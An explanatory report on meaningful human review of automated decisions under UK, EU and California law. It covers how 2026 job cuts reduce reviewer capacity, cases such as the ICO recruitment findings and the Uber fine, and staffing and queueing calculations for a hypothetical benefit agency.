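# Meaningful human review of automated decisions when staffing is reduced

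## Human review of automated decisions, and how staff cuts reach it

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks decisions that software has made about other people, such as whether they receive a benefit, get a loan or reach an interview. Organisations use it to catch the software's mistakes, and UK data protection law entitles people to ask for it after certain decisions. Review takes trained staff and time. During 2026 several large employers announced job cuts and named artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason, so some organisations may now have more automated decisions to check and fewer people to check them.

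An automated decision is an outcome for a person or a case that software produces or largely determines. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes systems with no AI or complex algorithms. It reserves the term "automated decision-making" for significant decisions that are solely automated, meaning that no person had a meaningful part in them, even if somebody clicked a button. Australia uses a wider definition. From 10 December 2026, its Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose certain programs that make significant decisions or are a key factor when a person makes them, according to the law firm Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). The wider definition is more useful for thinking about review because software can settle a case well before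 a person gives final approval.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they made solely automated decisions in 2024, as did 10% of the larger ones. Government uses decision-making software more heavily. By November 2025, public bodies had entered more than 100 tools in an official register of algorithms that strongly influence decisions, including tools for scoring the risk of Universal Credit claims and for detecting welfare fraud.

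### From the software's output to the claimant

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for help with her rent and declares her wages. The benefit agency's software compares her declaration with tax records, in which her employer has entered two months' pay under one month. The figures conflict, so the software treats the higher one as her income and returns a refusal. This has not affected her yet, but overnight the system sends her a letter. The payment she was counting on does not arrive, and by the end of the month she is behind with the rent.

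A caseworker could have opened the file before the letter went out, seen that wages doubled one month and vanished the next, worked out what the employer did, and approved the claim. That caseworker would be a reviewer, someone who checks an automated decision and can change it. Any such change is an override, whether the reviewer was right or wrong.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, puts most weight on this moment because a person can still stop the output before it does any harm. In one example close to the invented claim, a welfare system that finds income records in conflict with declared income should alert a person and, where necessary, hand the case over. The EDPS also warns against assuming that this will happen, because a system can register high uncertainty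 and carry on if its designers gave it no way to defer to anyone. Whether a caseworker ever opens the woman's file therefore depends on whether somebody had already written a rule for referring cases like hers.

The next chance for human review comes after the refusal has taken effect. The agency can take a random sample of finished decisions and have staff decide them again. If the sample includes the claimant's case, she may get her money late. If it doesn't, the review does not help her, though the agency still learns roughly how often its software errs.

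She can also ask for human review, but she has to understand that the decision may be wrong, find out how to challenge it, and make her case while short of money. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, gives an organisation up to one month to act on a request, plus two more if it is complex. Even a correct answer at the end of that time would leave her with months of arrears.

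The ICO has easily confused names for the first and last of these points. It calls a person's part in a decision before it takes effect "human involvement", and a person's review of an automated decision afterwards, at the request of whoever it affects, "human intervention". Checking a sample of decisions is neither, and the ICO says spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention because the affected person does not initiate them. An agency with an excellent sampling programme therefore still owes the woman a review when she asks for one. In practice the same experienced caseworkers may do all three jobs, so time spent on one is unavailable for the others.

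Organisations' own accounts of how much they check AI outputs should be treated with caution. In government research that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. Those answers cover every kind of AI, including uses that make no decisions about people. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the regulator looked more closely at recruitment, most employers thought their tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making those decisions in practice.

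### How lower headcount reaches review

Most obviously, a staff cut leaves fewer reviewers, so the organisation must let more decisions take effect without review or make people wait longer. In the rent case, letters go out on files that a caseworker would previously have opened first. Later stages of review are also affected, as staff check smaller samples and requests for review build up. Managers can at least see this happening if they record what share of decisions a person has looked at.

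Reviewers can also have more decisions to check even if no one loses their job. The ICO lists the ability to manage larger operations as a benefit of automated decision-making, and lists as a risk that errors, such as out-of-date data, can spread quickly to large numbers of people. If the number of decisions grows but the review team does not, and the organisation still requires a person to see every case, reviewers will have less time for each one.

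The ICO gives a case study from recruitment in which a tool scores each candidate red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated because the manager has rubber-stamped them, while a successful candidate in the same process receives a real assessment. This weakens review as a protection, because the candidates with the most to lose from a wrong score get the least attention. The ICO often saw evidence of this pattern among employers facing high volumes of applications, but does not estimate how many suitable candidates were rejected this way.

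Nicolas Spatola, who studies how people make judgments with automated help, offers an explanation in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). He argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead officials to accept automated decisions routinely instead of scrutinising them, above all where questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. His article is an opinion piece that draws partly on his own experiments, but the mechanism fits the hiring manager well, because a reviewer who stops to query one rejection falls behind on the next forty.

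Staff cuts can also remove the people who know the work well enough to disagree. The caseworker in the rent case needed time, but she also had to know that employers sometimes enter two months' pay together, and to trust that knowledge over an output that looked certain. The EDPS notes that operators may defer to a system because they feel insufficiently qualified to challenge it, and that some hold back because they fear the consequences of overriding it when it was right. An agency that replaces its longest-serving caseworkers with newcomers on short contracts can lose most of the disagreement with the system, even if it keeps the same number of reviewers and the same minutes per case. The caseworkers who stay may also lose skill if they no longer decide cases from scratch.

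Overwork and lost expertise among reviewers are harder to detect than missing staff, and headcount is a poor guide to either. Every decision still has a reviewer's name against it, and when a team has stopped disagreeing with the automated system, its logs can look much like those of a team that had nothing to disagree about.

### The job cuts of 2026

Some employers automate part of the work and then find that they need fewer people. Others cut posts for budget reasons and then turn to software to fill the gap. The order matters for review because, when the software arrives before the cuts, staff who know the work can watch it and learn where it fails. An employer that cuts first introduces untried software just after losing the people best placed to notice its mistakes.

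Barclays is closer to the first pattern. The bank expects to cut about 5,000 jobs in 2026, 5% of its workforce, according to ITWeb's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026). Around 60% of its restructuring actions affect support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", said its finance director, Anna Cross. She also said that better customer-facing technology had reduced call centre volumes by 10% over the past year. The chief executive, CS Venkatakrishnan, called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake" and credited most of the efficiency gains so far to investment in the underlying infrastructure, according to the Hindustan Times' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs globally this year* (2026).

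Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz, plans to cut as many as 1,800 jobs as it adopts AI, as Kahl (2026) reported in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*. The chief executive confirmed that AI was the cause, according to Sellers (2026) in *Allianz confirms hundreds of job cuts as AI reshapes insurance*. Travel insurers decide many small claims, the kind of work where people check automated decisions, so the cuts could well reach reviewers. Across the insurance industry, job cuts are intensifying while it remains unclear whether the technology that the savings pay for is delivering what firms expect, according to Snape (2026) in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*

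The payments company Block made the largest cut relative to its size. It eliminated about 4,000 jobs in February, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited AI-enabled productivity and smaller teams, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* (2026). Other employers have rejected that explanation for their own cuts. Etsy's chief executive said AI had not driven its cut of about 220 jobs in August.

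An employer's stated reason for job cuts is weak evidence of what happened to the work. Fabian Stephany, a researcher quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026), doubted that the layoffs reflected true efficiency gains and suggested that AI made a good excuse. In Australia, unions and experts say that blue-chip companies increasingly cite AI while they cut jobs and move work offshore (Jose and Chen, *Australian Companies Face 'AI Washing' Claims After Wave of Job Cuts, Offshoring*, 2026). If review moves offshore too, the new reviewers may have the time to do it but lack the local knowledge to spot a payroll quirk.

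The most widely quoted totals come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the cuts employers announce. Employers cited AI in 120,136 announced cuts between January and September 2026, about 21% of the total (ITWeb), compared with 54,836 in all of 2025 (Outlook Business). By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the main stated reason for the year, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). AI rebounded in November, when employers cited it in 28% of that month's cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that insurers and makers of consumer goods were now citing AI, as well as technology companies, as reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026). Even so, announced cuts from all causes were 41% lower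 in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier.

The job-cut figures do not show how many reviewers lost their jobs. Challenger counts announced plans, some of which will take years to carry out. Its November figures, reported in Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026), group the cuts by stated reason and by industry, so they do not distinguish a claims checker from a software developer at the same insurer. Barclays' statement that support functions bear most of its restructuring is a little more specific, but support functions include much besides review. The effect on review has to be measured inside each organisation, from its reviewers' hours and its volume of decisions.

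Some layoffs may themselves be automated decisions that nobody reviewed. ResumeTemplates, a careers company, surveyed 1,000 managers at large US firms in July 2026, and 59% said they used AI in layoff decisions. The survey also found that 43% had let an AI system finalise a layoff without human review. IBTimes UK applies that percentage in one place to managers who use AI for layoffs and in another to all managers surveyed, so the overall share could be about a quarter or over two fifths. Either would be high for such a serious decision, but the evidence comes from a single commercial survey.

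### Saving labour and keeping trust

The ICO says automated recruitment tools necessarily reduce human involvement, "since they are explicitly designed to reduce human labour". It adds that trust cannot be built without fairness and consistency, and that human involvement works as a safeguard only if every candidate gets it, including those with low scores. Its research on public attitudes found "a central tension" between wanting to adopt these systems for efficiency and needing to keep human oversight. The ICO also reports that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

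The regulator lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement in the decision about each candidate and solely automated decisions with legal safeguards, including the right to human intervention. Both options need staff. Reviewing every file properly uses up much of the labour that the software was bought to save, and fully automating the decisions moves the work to whoever answers the challenges.

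Suppose an organisation, the example agency, makes 20,000 automated decisions a week, 4% of them wrong, and is cutting its reviewers from 160 to 60. A proper review takes 12 minutes. Each reviewer has 25 hours a week for reviewing and catches 70% of the wrong decisions they see.

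## What the law counts as a meaningful review

Whether the example agency's 60 remaining reviewers are enough depends first on what counts as a review. Data protection rules in the UK, the EU and California differ over when an organisation may leave a decision to software, but they describe a meaningful review in similar terms. A person has to look at the case before the outcome takes effect, and must have the relevant facts, enough competence to question the software, and the authority to change the result. They also have to think about each case rather than approve it out of habit.

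A caseworker who caught the error in the rent claim before the letter went out would meet every requirement for a meaningful review. A colleague with the same training and powers would not meet them if she clicked through forty refusals in ten minutes, because she would not have considered any of them.

Human review matters in law for two reasons, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths. It helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and so which rules apply, and an organisation may also have a separate duty to provide it. The report adds that public bodies often owe people review and transparency under other rules, even where a decision falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions. Having a competent person review every file therefore does not discharge all of a council's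 duties.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK has its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's article on automated decisions with four new ones, 22A to 22D (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards.

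Article 22A, in the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging the question to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as the risk of fraud. The new articles cover decisions with a legal effect, such as refusing a benefit, or a similarly significant one. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in the Data Protection Act's *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), cover these effects only when they are adverse.

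The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the fullest account of "meaningful". It is part of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that the regulator published on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO planned to publish the final text in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* (2026). The ICO seems to have missed that date, since its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. Until then, organisations have a one-sentence binding definition and the regulator's provisional interpretation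 of it.

The regulator changed during the wait. On 30 September 2026, a new body called the Information Commission took over the functions of the Information Commissioner's Office, as the UK's culture and digital department (DCMS) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A board now runs it instead of a single commissioner. It is still called the ICO, which now stands for Information Commission's Office, according to Mondaq's *What The ICO's Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026).

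The draft first has to separate decisions from rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it takes and a machine rejects the others, the ICO regards the shop's managers as having made the decision. If a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and blocks a lease, the system has made a decision about that person. The rent case falls between these examples. The agency could argue that its staff wrote the rule "where two income figures conflict, use the higher" and that the software only applied it. That argument looks weak, because the software compared two sets of the woman's records and reached a conclusion about her earnings, but an agency with simple software might well try it.

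Under the ICO's criteria, a person reviewing a decision made by software should assess it while the outcome can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

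The ICO also does not count designing the system or entering the data as meaningful involvement, because neither gives anyone control over a particular result. It contrasts this with a manager who receives an automatic alert that an employee has often been late, reviews the clocking-in data, and then decides to issue a warning.

The criterion on competence concerns the reviewer's understanding of the system, but spotting the error in the rent case took knowledge of how employers run their payrolls. This gap matters when experienced staff leave. The ICO asks for reviewers to be "suitably trained and qualified", which could cover knowledge of the work, but an agency that reads the criterion narrowly could replace its experienced staff and believe it still complies.

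### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO examined how closely recruitment practice met this standard. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* (2026), or over 30, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). Its main finding was that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process.

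Most of the tools used algorithms to analyse written applications and skills tests and give each candidate a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter had set for qualities such as adaptability. Employers generally told hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand, and argued that this was meaningful involvement. The ICO was not persuaded, because employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

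The law applies to each decision separately, so one manager's work in a single afternoon can include both real reviews and solely automated rejections. This can happen even when the process appears sound, as in the red, amber and green case described earlier, where the manager was trained and had the power to advance anyone.

The ICO also describes a recruiter whose review is meaningful, though it takes far more time than just reading the green ratings. She goes through every candidate's score, profile and interview responses, looks at other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each person advances.

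The ICO's study covered about thirty employers, too few to show how common rubber-stamping is across the economy, and the ICO does not report how many of the rejected candidates deserved an interview. It cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Those respondents knew they were automating decisions, but most of the employers in the ICO's study did not. Many suppliers had not designed or marketed their tools to make decisions, so a supplier's label is poor evidence of how a customer uses its product.

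The ICO has since taken the same view outside recruitment. In its November report on advertising, it notes that a decision with some human involvement can still fall under the rules, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026). The ICO also expects human oversight to involve more than looking at a campaign's results afterwards.

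### Scores, drivers and symbolic review in the EU

In 1978 France barred its courts from basing judgments about human behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo recounts. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR now restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

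The authorities' guidelines also cover reviewers who exist mainly for show. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a phrase from the guidelines that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) quotes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a person at the end of the process. It ruled that when SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, produces a score, this can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Before this ruling, a credit agency could say that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. Now the score may count as the decision even if a bank employee reviews the file afterwards, unless the employee gives real weight to something else. The same reasoning could apply to a benefit agency whose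 fraud scores come from a contractor and whose caseworkers almost always follow them.

The largest penalty for breaking Article 22 was for a simpler case, in which nobody reviewed the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some when the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022.

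The Dutch authority based its finding against Uber on "the complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026). Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company has appealed, so a court may take a different view of the facts. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations.

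In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's claim that staff had reviewed the fraud findings against several drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court concluded that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. It also found automated decisions in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Uber ruling suggests that an employer cutting staff may need to give a court evidence of what its reviewers did, not just state that people check the output. The ICO's draft likewise tells organisations to record how a person was involved.

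### What a reviewer should be able to see

The Dutch authority goes further than the ICO on the facts a reviewer needs, requiring reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The requirement is part of its tool for people who design or carry out human review, which it put out for consultation in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version, released on 23 July 2025, keeps the requirement.

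The consultation version gives three examples of why a reviewer may need to look beyond the algorithm's output. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, but a person would quickly spot the typing error. An address field may be empty because the applicant's address is protected. An algorithm may flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the diary shows a dentist's appointment. In each case, the algorithm either lacked the relevant information or was not built to interpret it. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which other information is relevant.

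The ICO's criterion refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based. In the rent claim, a reviewer who looked again at the same two income figures could say they had met it, and would probably refuse the claim again. On the Dutch approach, the reviewer should be able to look at payslips or telephone the claimant. That is much more likely to expose the mistake, but it takes longer, and a manager who sets a target of a few minutes per file has in effect ruled it out.

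The authority wants limits on enquiries, because extra questions can distress people and data protection law discourages collecting more information than a decision needs. It also accepts that people have their own biases and may judge some variables less accurately than an algorithm. It suggests letting software check criteria such as a minimum number of years' experience, and having a person judge matters such as the quality of a cover letter.

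Reviewers may also have formal authority to change the outcome but find it hard to use. In one of the tool's examples, a firm that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. They can still overturn a refusal, but doing so goes against their employer's wishes. In another, an interviewer doubts a candidate's leadership but hesitates because the doubt is only an impression, while an algorithm has given the candidate a precise score of 9 based on a cover letter. A written power to override helps them little unless the organisation accepts professional judgment as a reason to use it.

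### Whether any law fixes staffing

The usual approach is to describe the reviewer and let the employer decide how many reviewers to employ and how long they spend on each case. Articles 22A to 22D, the EU's Article 22 and the ICO's criteria set no figure for either.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The duties for these uses now start on 2 December 2027. Article 14 requires the system's developer to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A team of any size could meet that description. The Act also concerns oversight of the system as a whole, so an organisation could appoint capable overseers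 and still let thousands of individual decisions take effect without anyone reviewing them. The GDPR would then treat those decisions as solely automated.

California's privacy agency uses a definition closer to the ICO's. From 1 January 2027, businesses using automated technology for significant decisions must comply with its rules unless a person is properly involved. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These rules don't set a caseload either.

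The clearest exception is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. There are exemptions in areas such as policing and border control, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule sets how many people must confirm each match but not how long they must spend on it, so two hurried checks would still meet the required number.

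Some regulators do address reviewers' working conditions. The Dutch tool has separate headings for workload, support and training, and Canada's federal government asks for more human involvement as the likely impact of a decision rises. In the UK, Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, when human involvement is or is not meaningful. A minister could conceivably use that power to specify that reviews done under an extreme caseload are not meaningful.

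Legislators have reasons not to set a minimum review time. Twelve minutes may be more than enough for a duplicate invoice but far too little for a disputed disability claim, and a legal minimum could easily become the standard allowance. However, if there is no minimum, an organisation can cut its review team by more than half without breaking any rule on the day of the cut. It breaks the rules later, in each case that reviewers fail to consider properly, and an outsider would need detailed records to detect this.

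The requirement to consider each case still limits how far staffing can fall. An organisation that claims a person was meaningfully involved in all its decisions needs enough staff hours for someone to have read every case. A regulator could multiply the number of weekly decisions by a plausible reading time and compare the result with the hours on the payroll.

### When an organisation cannot review everything

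A UK organisation without enough staff hours to review every decision meaningfully can treat some or all decisions as solely automated and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. It must then give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

This option is more limited when an organisation uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, because it then needs the person's explicit consent or has to meet a stricter test. For a benefit agency, that test would usually mean showing that the law requires or authorises the decision and that a substantial public interest justifies using the data. The agency could therefore find it easy to automate an ordinary rent claim but much harder to automate one that depends on a disability. The option is narrower in the EU, where even an ordinary decision has to fit one of the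 three exceptions in Article 22. A travel insurer that handles claims in both places may need different arrangements for the same kind of claim.

The best argument for choosing the safeguards is that a pretended review gives people neither a real assessment nor the rights that come with an automated decision. In the ICO's case, nobody really assessed the red candidates. The employer believed that a manager had decided, so it had no reason to tell them that software had rejected them or to offer them a human review. They would have had a right to both if the employer had admitted that the rejections were automated. Labelling decisions as automated also lets an organisation focus its reviewers on cases where somebody has given a reason to suspect a mistake, instead of spreading their time so thinly that no file gets proper attention.

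However, the safeguards rely on the person affected to start the correction. The rent claimant may not know about the payroll entries that caused her refusal. A good explanation would help. According to Rijo, the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. But people who get a clear explanation still need the time and confidence to act on it.

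Relying on people to challenge decisions also hides some errors. A tenant whom the software overpays has no reason to complain, and may discover the mistake only when the agency demands the money back. Few complaints could mean that the software works well or that people gave up, and an organisation that drops advance review loses one way of telling which.

The safeguards are easier to defend where a late correction repairs most of the harm. The ICO gives the example of a bank that automatically decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, with no human review unless the customer challenges the result. Someone wrongly refused a higher limit can usually wait a few weeks for it, but a tenant in arrears may lose her home in that time. The agency therefore has a much stronger reason to keep a caseworker reviewing refusals like hers before it issues them, even if it automates its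 other decisions.

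## How many reviewers a volume of decisions needs

An agency that wants caseworkers to review refusals before they go out needs enough reviewer time to review each one properly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of decisions in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Coverage, the share of decisions that can receive a proper review, is C/(V × L).

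Naito had patent offices, courts and academic journals in mind, and he calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is hardly in doubt, but an organisation can easily use the wrong numbers in it, especially the wrong number of minutes.

The example agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, and reviewing each one for 12 minutes takes 4,000 hours. At 25 review hours per person, that requires 160 reviewers, the number the agency had before the cuts. The 60 who remain have 1,500 hours a week, enough to review 7,500 decisions (37.5%) properly or to spend 4.5 minutes on each of the 20,000.

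The software gets 800 of the 20,000 decisions wrong. The old team reviewed every decision and corrected 70% of the errors, or 560. If the smaller team picks its 7,500 cases at random, it will see about 300 errors and correct 210.

| Each week | 160 reviewers | 60 reviewers, proper reviews | 60 reviewers, every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review hours | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Minutes per case | 12 | 12 | 4.5 |
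| Cases looked at | 20,000 | 7,500 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions seen | 800 | 300 | 800 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 560 | 210 | Depends on the catch rate at this speed |

Even the full team missed 240 wrong decisions a week, and the cut adds another 350. Each reviewer corrects 3.5 decisions a week, which works out to about seven hours of review per correction. A finance director could use that figure to argue for the cut, and the argument gets stronger as the software improves. If the error rate halved, each correction would take more than 14 hours. Whether seven hours is too much depends on how a wrong decision affects the person who receives it. It seems a small amount of time when a tenant may lose her home.

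If reviewers spent 4.5 minutes on every case, the agency could still say that a person had looked at each one, but it would risk having all 20,000 decisions count as solely automated. With 7,500 proper reviews, it at least knows which 12,500 people are owed the safeguards. To match the 210 corrections from proper reviews, the hurried reviewers would have to catch just over 26% of the wrong decisions. They might manage that, since some errors are obvious at a glance, although people generally check less well at speed. But they would miss most mistakes that take an enquiry to expose, like the one in the rent claim.

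Coverage also falls if the caseload grows faster than the team. Naito shows that when work grows by a fixed percentage each year and an organisation adds only a fixed number of reviewer hours, the work eventually exceeds the hours available, however much spare capacity there was at the start. With work growing at 30% a year and no other hiring, doubling the staff once delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years. His argument applies where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as a patent office receiving applications drafted with AI. The number of tenants limits the number of rent claims, so a benefit agency would probably face slower growth.

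### Why averages mislead

The agency's figure of 25 hours a week applies only when a reviewer is at work. When a tenth of the team is on leave, ill or in training, the remaining 54 people can review 6,750 cases a week. In August, when a fifth is away, the team can review 6,000. Hiring lowers capacity before raising it, because experienced reviewers have to stop reviewing to train the newcomers.

The caseload varies too. Suppose the old team of 160 received 16,000 decisions one week and 24,000 the next. On average, it would have exactly the hours it needed. But reviewers could not use their spare time in the quiet week on claims that nobody had made yet, and in the busy week 4,000 cases would have to wait or go out unreviewed. A team sized for the average therefore falls short in every busy week. For a benefit agency, that may be just after a large local employer closes and many people are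 claiming for the first time.

An average review time can understate the number of reviewers needed once an agency stops reviewing simple decisions. Suppose half of the agency's decisions are simple and take 6 minutes to review, while the other half take 18, for an average of 12. If the agency lets the simple ones take effect without review, it halves the number of files but cuts the total review time by only a quarter. A manager using the old average would calculate that 80 reviewers are enough for the remaining 10,000 files, but those files take 3,000 hours to review and need 120 reviewers.

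This mistake is likely wherever software takes over the easy cases first. Reviewers then finish fewer cases per hour even though they are working as hard as before, and a manager who doesn't know that the mix has changed may conclude that they have become slow. The agency can avoid this by keeping a separate review time for each type of case and recalculating whenever it changes which cases it sends to people.

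### How a backlog grows

Suppose the agency sends 8,000 cases a week to its 60 reviewers, who can handle 7,500. Utilisation, the work arriving divided by the capacity to do it, is then about 107%. The backlog grows by 500 cases a week and reaches 6,000 after 12 weeks. If reviewers take cases in order, clearing those 6,000 first adds 0.8 weeks, or four working days, to the wait for a new case. After a year the wait is about three and a half weeks, and a claimant whose payment depends on the review goes unpaid for that time.

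Under Little's law, a general rule in queueing theory, the average number of cases in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. The law applies to long-run averages in a stable queue. This queue is growing, but dividing the backlog by the rate at which staff clear it still gives a sound estimate of the wait for somebody joining now. An outsider can also use the law to check an organisation's claims. If an agency has 15,000 reviews open and steadily completes 7,500 a week, its average case takes about two weeks, whatever its published target.

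The backlog built up because the agency was four reviewers short. Each reviewer handles 125 cases a week, so the agency needed 64 reviewers to keep pace and had 60. Raising the team to 64 would only stop the backlog from growing. Clearing it over the following 12 weeks would take 68.

Queues can form even when reviewers have enough hours, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest textbook model, cases reach a single reviewer at random and each takes a random amount of time. The average number of cases on her desk, including the one she is working on, is u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. At 80% utilisation she has 4 cases on average, and at 95% she has 19. If a review averages 12 minutes, then by Little's law the average time from arrival to completion is one hour at 80% utilisation and four hours at 95%.

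A pool of 60 reviewers who can all take any case avoids most of these delays, because one of them is usually about to become free. An agency that has kept only one specialist in disability claims is much closer to the single-reviewer model. Keeping her fully occupied may look efficient on a staffing report, but it makes people with disability claims wait longer.

Managers can at least see a backlog, but none would form if the 60 reviewers kept up with 8,000 cases by cutting each review from 12 minutes to 11 minutes and 15 seconds. A cut that small may do little harm, but reviewers could absorb each later increase in cases the same way. Unless the agency has decided in advance what happens when cases exceed the reviewers' capacity, they will probably speed up.

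### Measuring the minutes

An agency can measure how long a proper review takes by having experienced caseworkers decide a sample of finished cases again, drawn at random from each type of work. The caseworkers don't see the software's answer or any earlier reviewer's decision, and they have no target to meet. The agency records the time they spend, including phone calls and looking things up. Ideally, two people decide each case separately. If they often disagree on one type of case, either the rules are unclear or the work needs more time than they gave it.

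Measuring review time need not take much staff time. If review times have a standard deviation of about 10 minutes, a random sample of 400 cases would put the average within roughly a minute of the true figure. With two caseworkers on each case and 12 minutes per decision, this would take 160 hours, about a tenth of the time the agency's 60 reviewers have in one week. Even a modest error in the estimated review time matters more than those hours. If a proper review takes 15 minutes rather than 12, coverage is 30%, not 37.5%.

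The measured time still needs some adjustment. It may be too high, because deciding a case from scratch can take longer than checking someone else's decision. But it may be too low for newcomers, who are slower than experienced caseworkers and may do much of the reviewing after a staff cut. Also, people who know a manager is timing them may not work at their usual pace. The agency could time some newcomers on the same cases and use the difference as a margin.

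Taking the average from the case management system would be cheaper, but past times depend on how long managers allowed. If the 60 reviewers rush through all 20,000 cases for a few months, the system will record an average of 4.5 minutes. A planner who puts that figure into the capacity condition will find that 60 reviewers are exactly enough, even though the average is that low because of the staffing cut.

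Patent examination offers some evidence of this danger. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Judged only by time per application, the examiners would have seemed more productive.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The US health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of how little time a review can take. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request.

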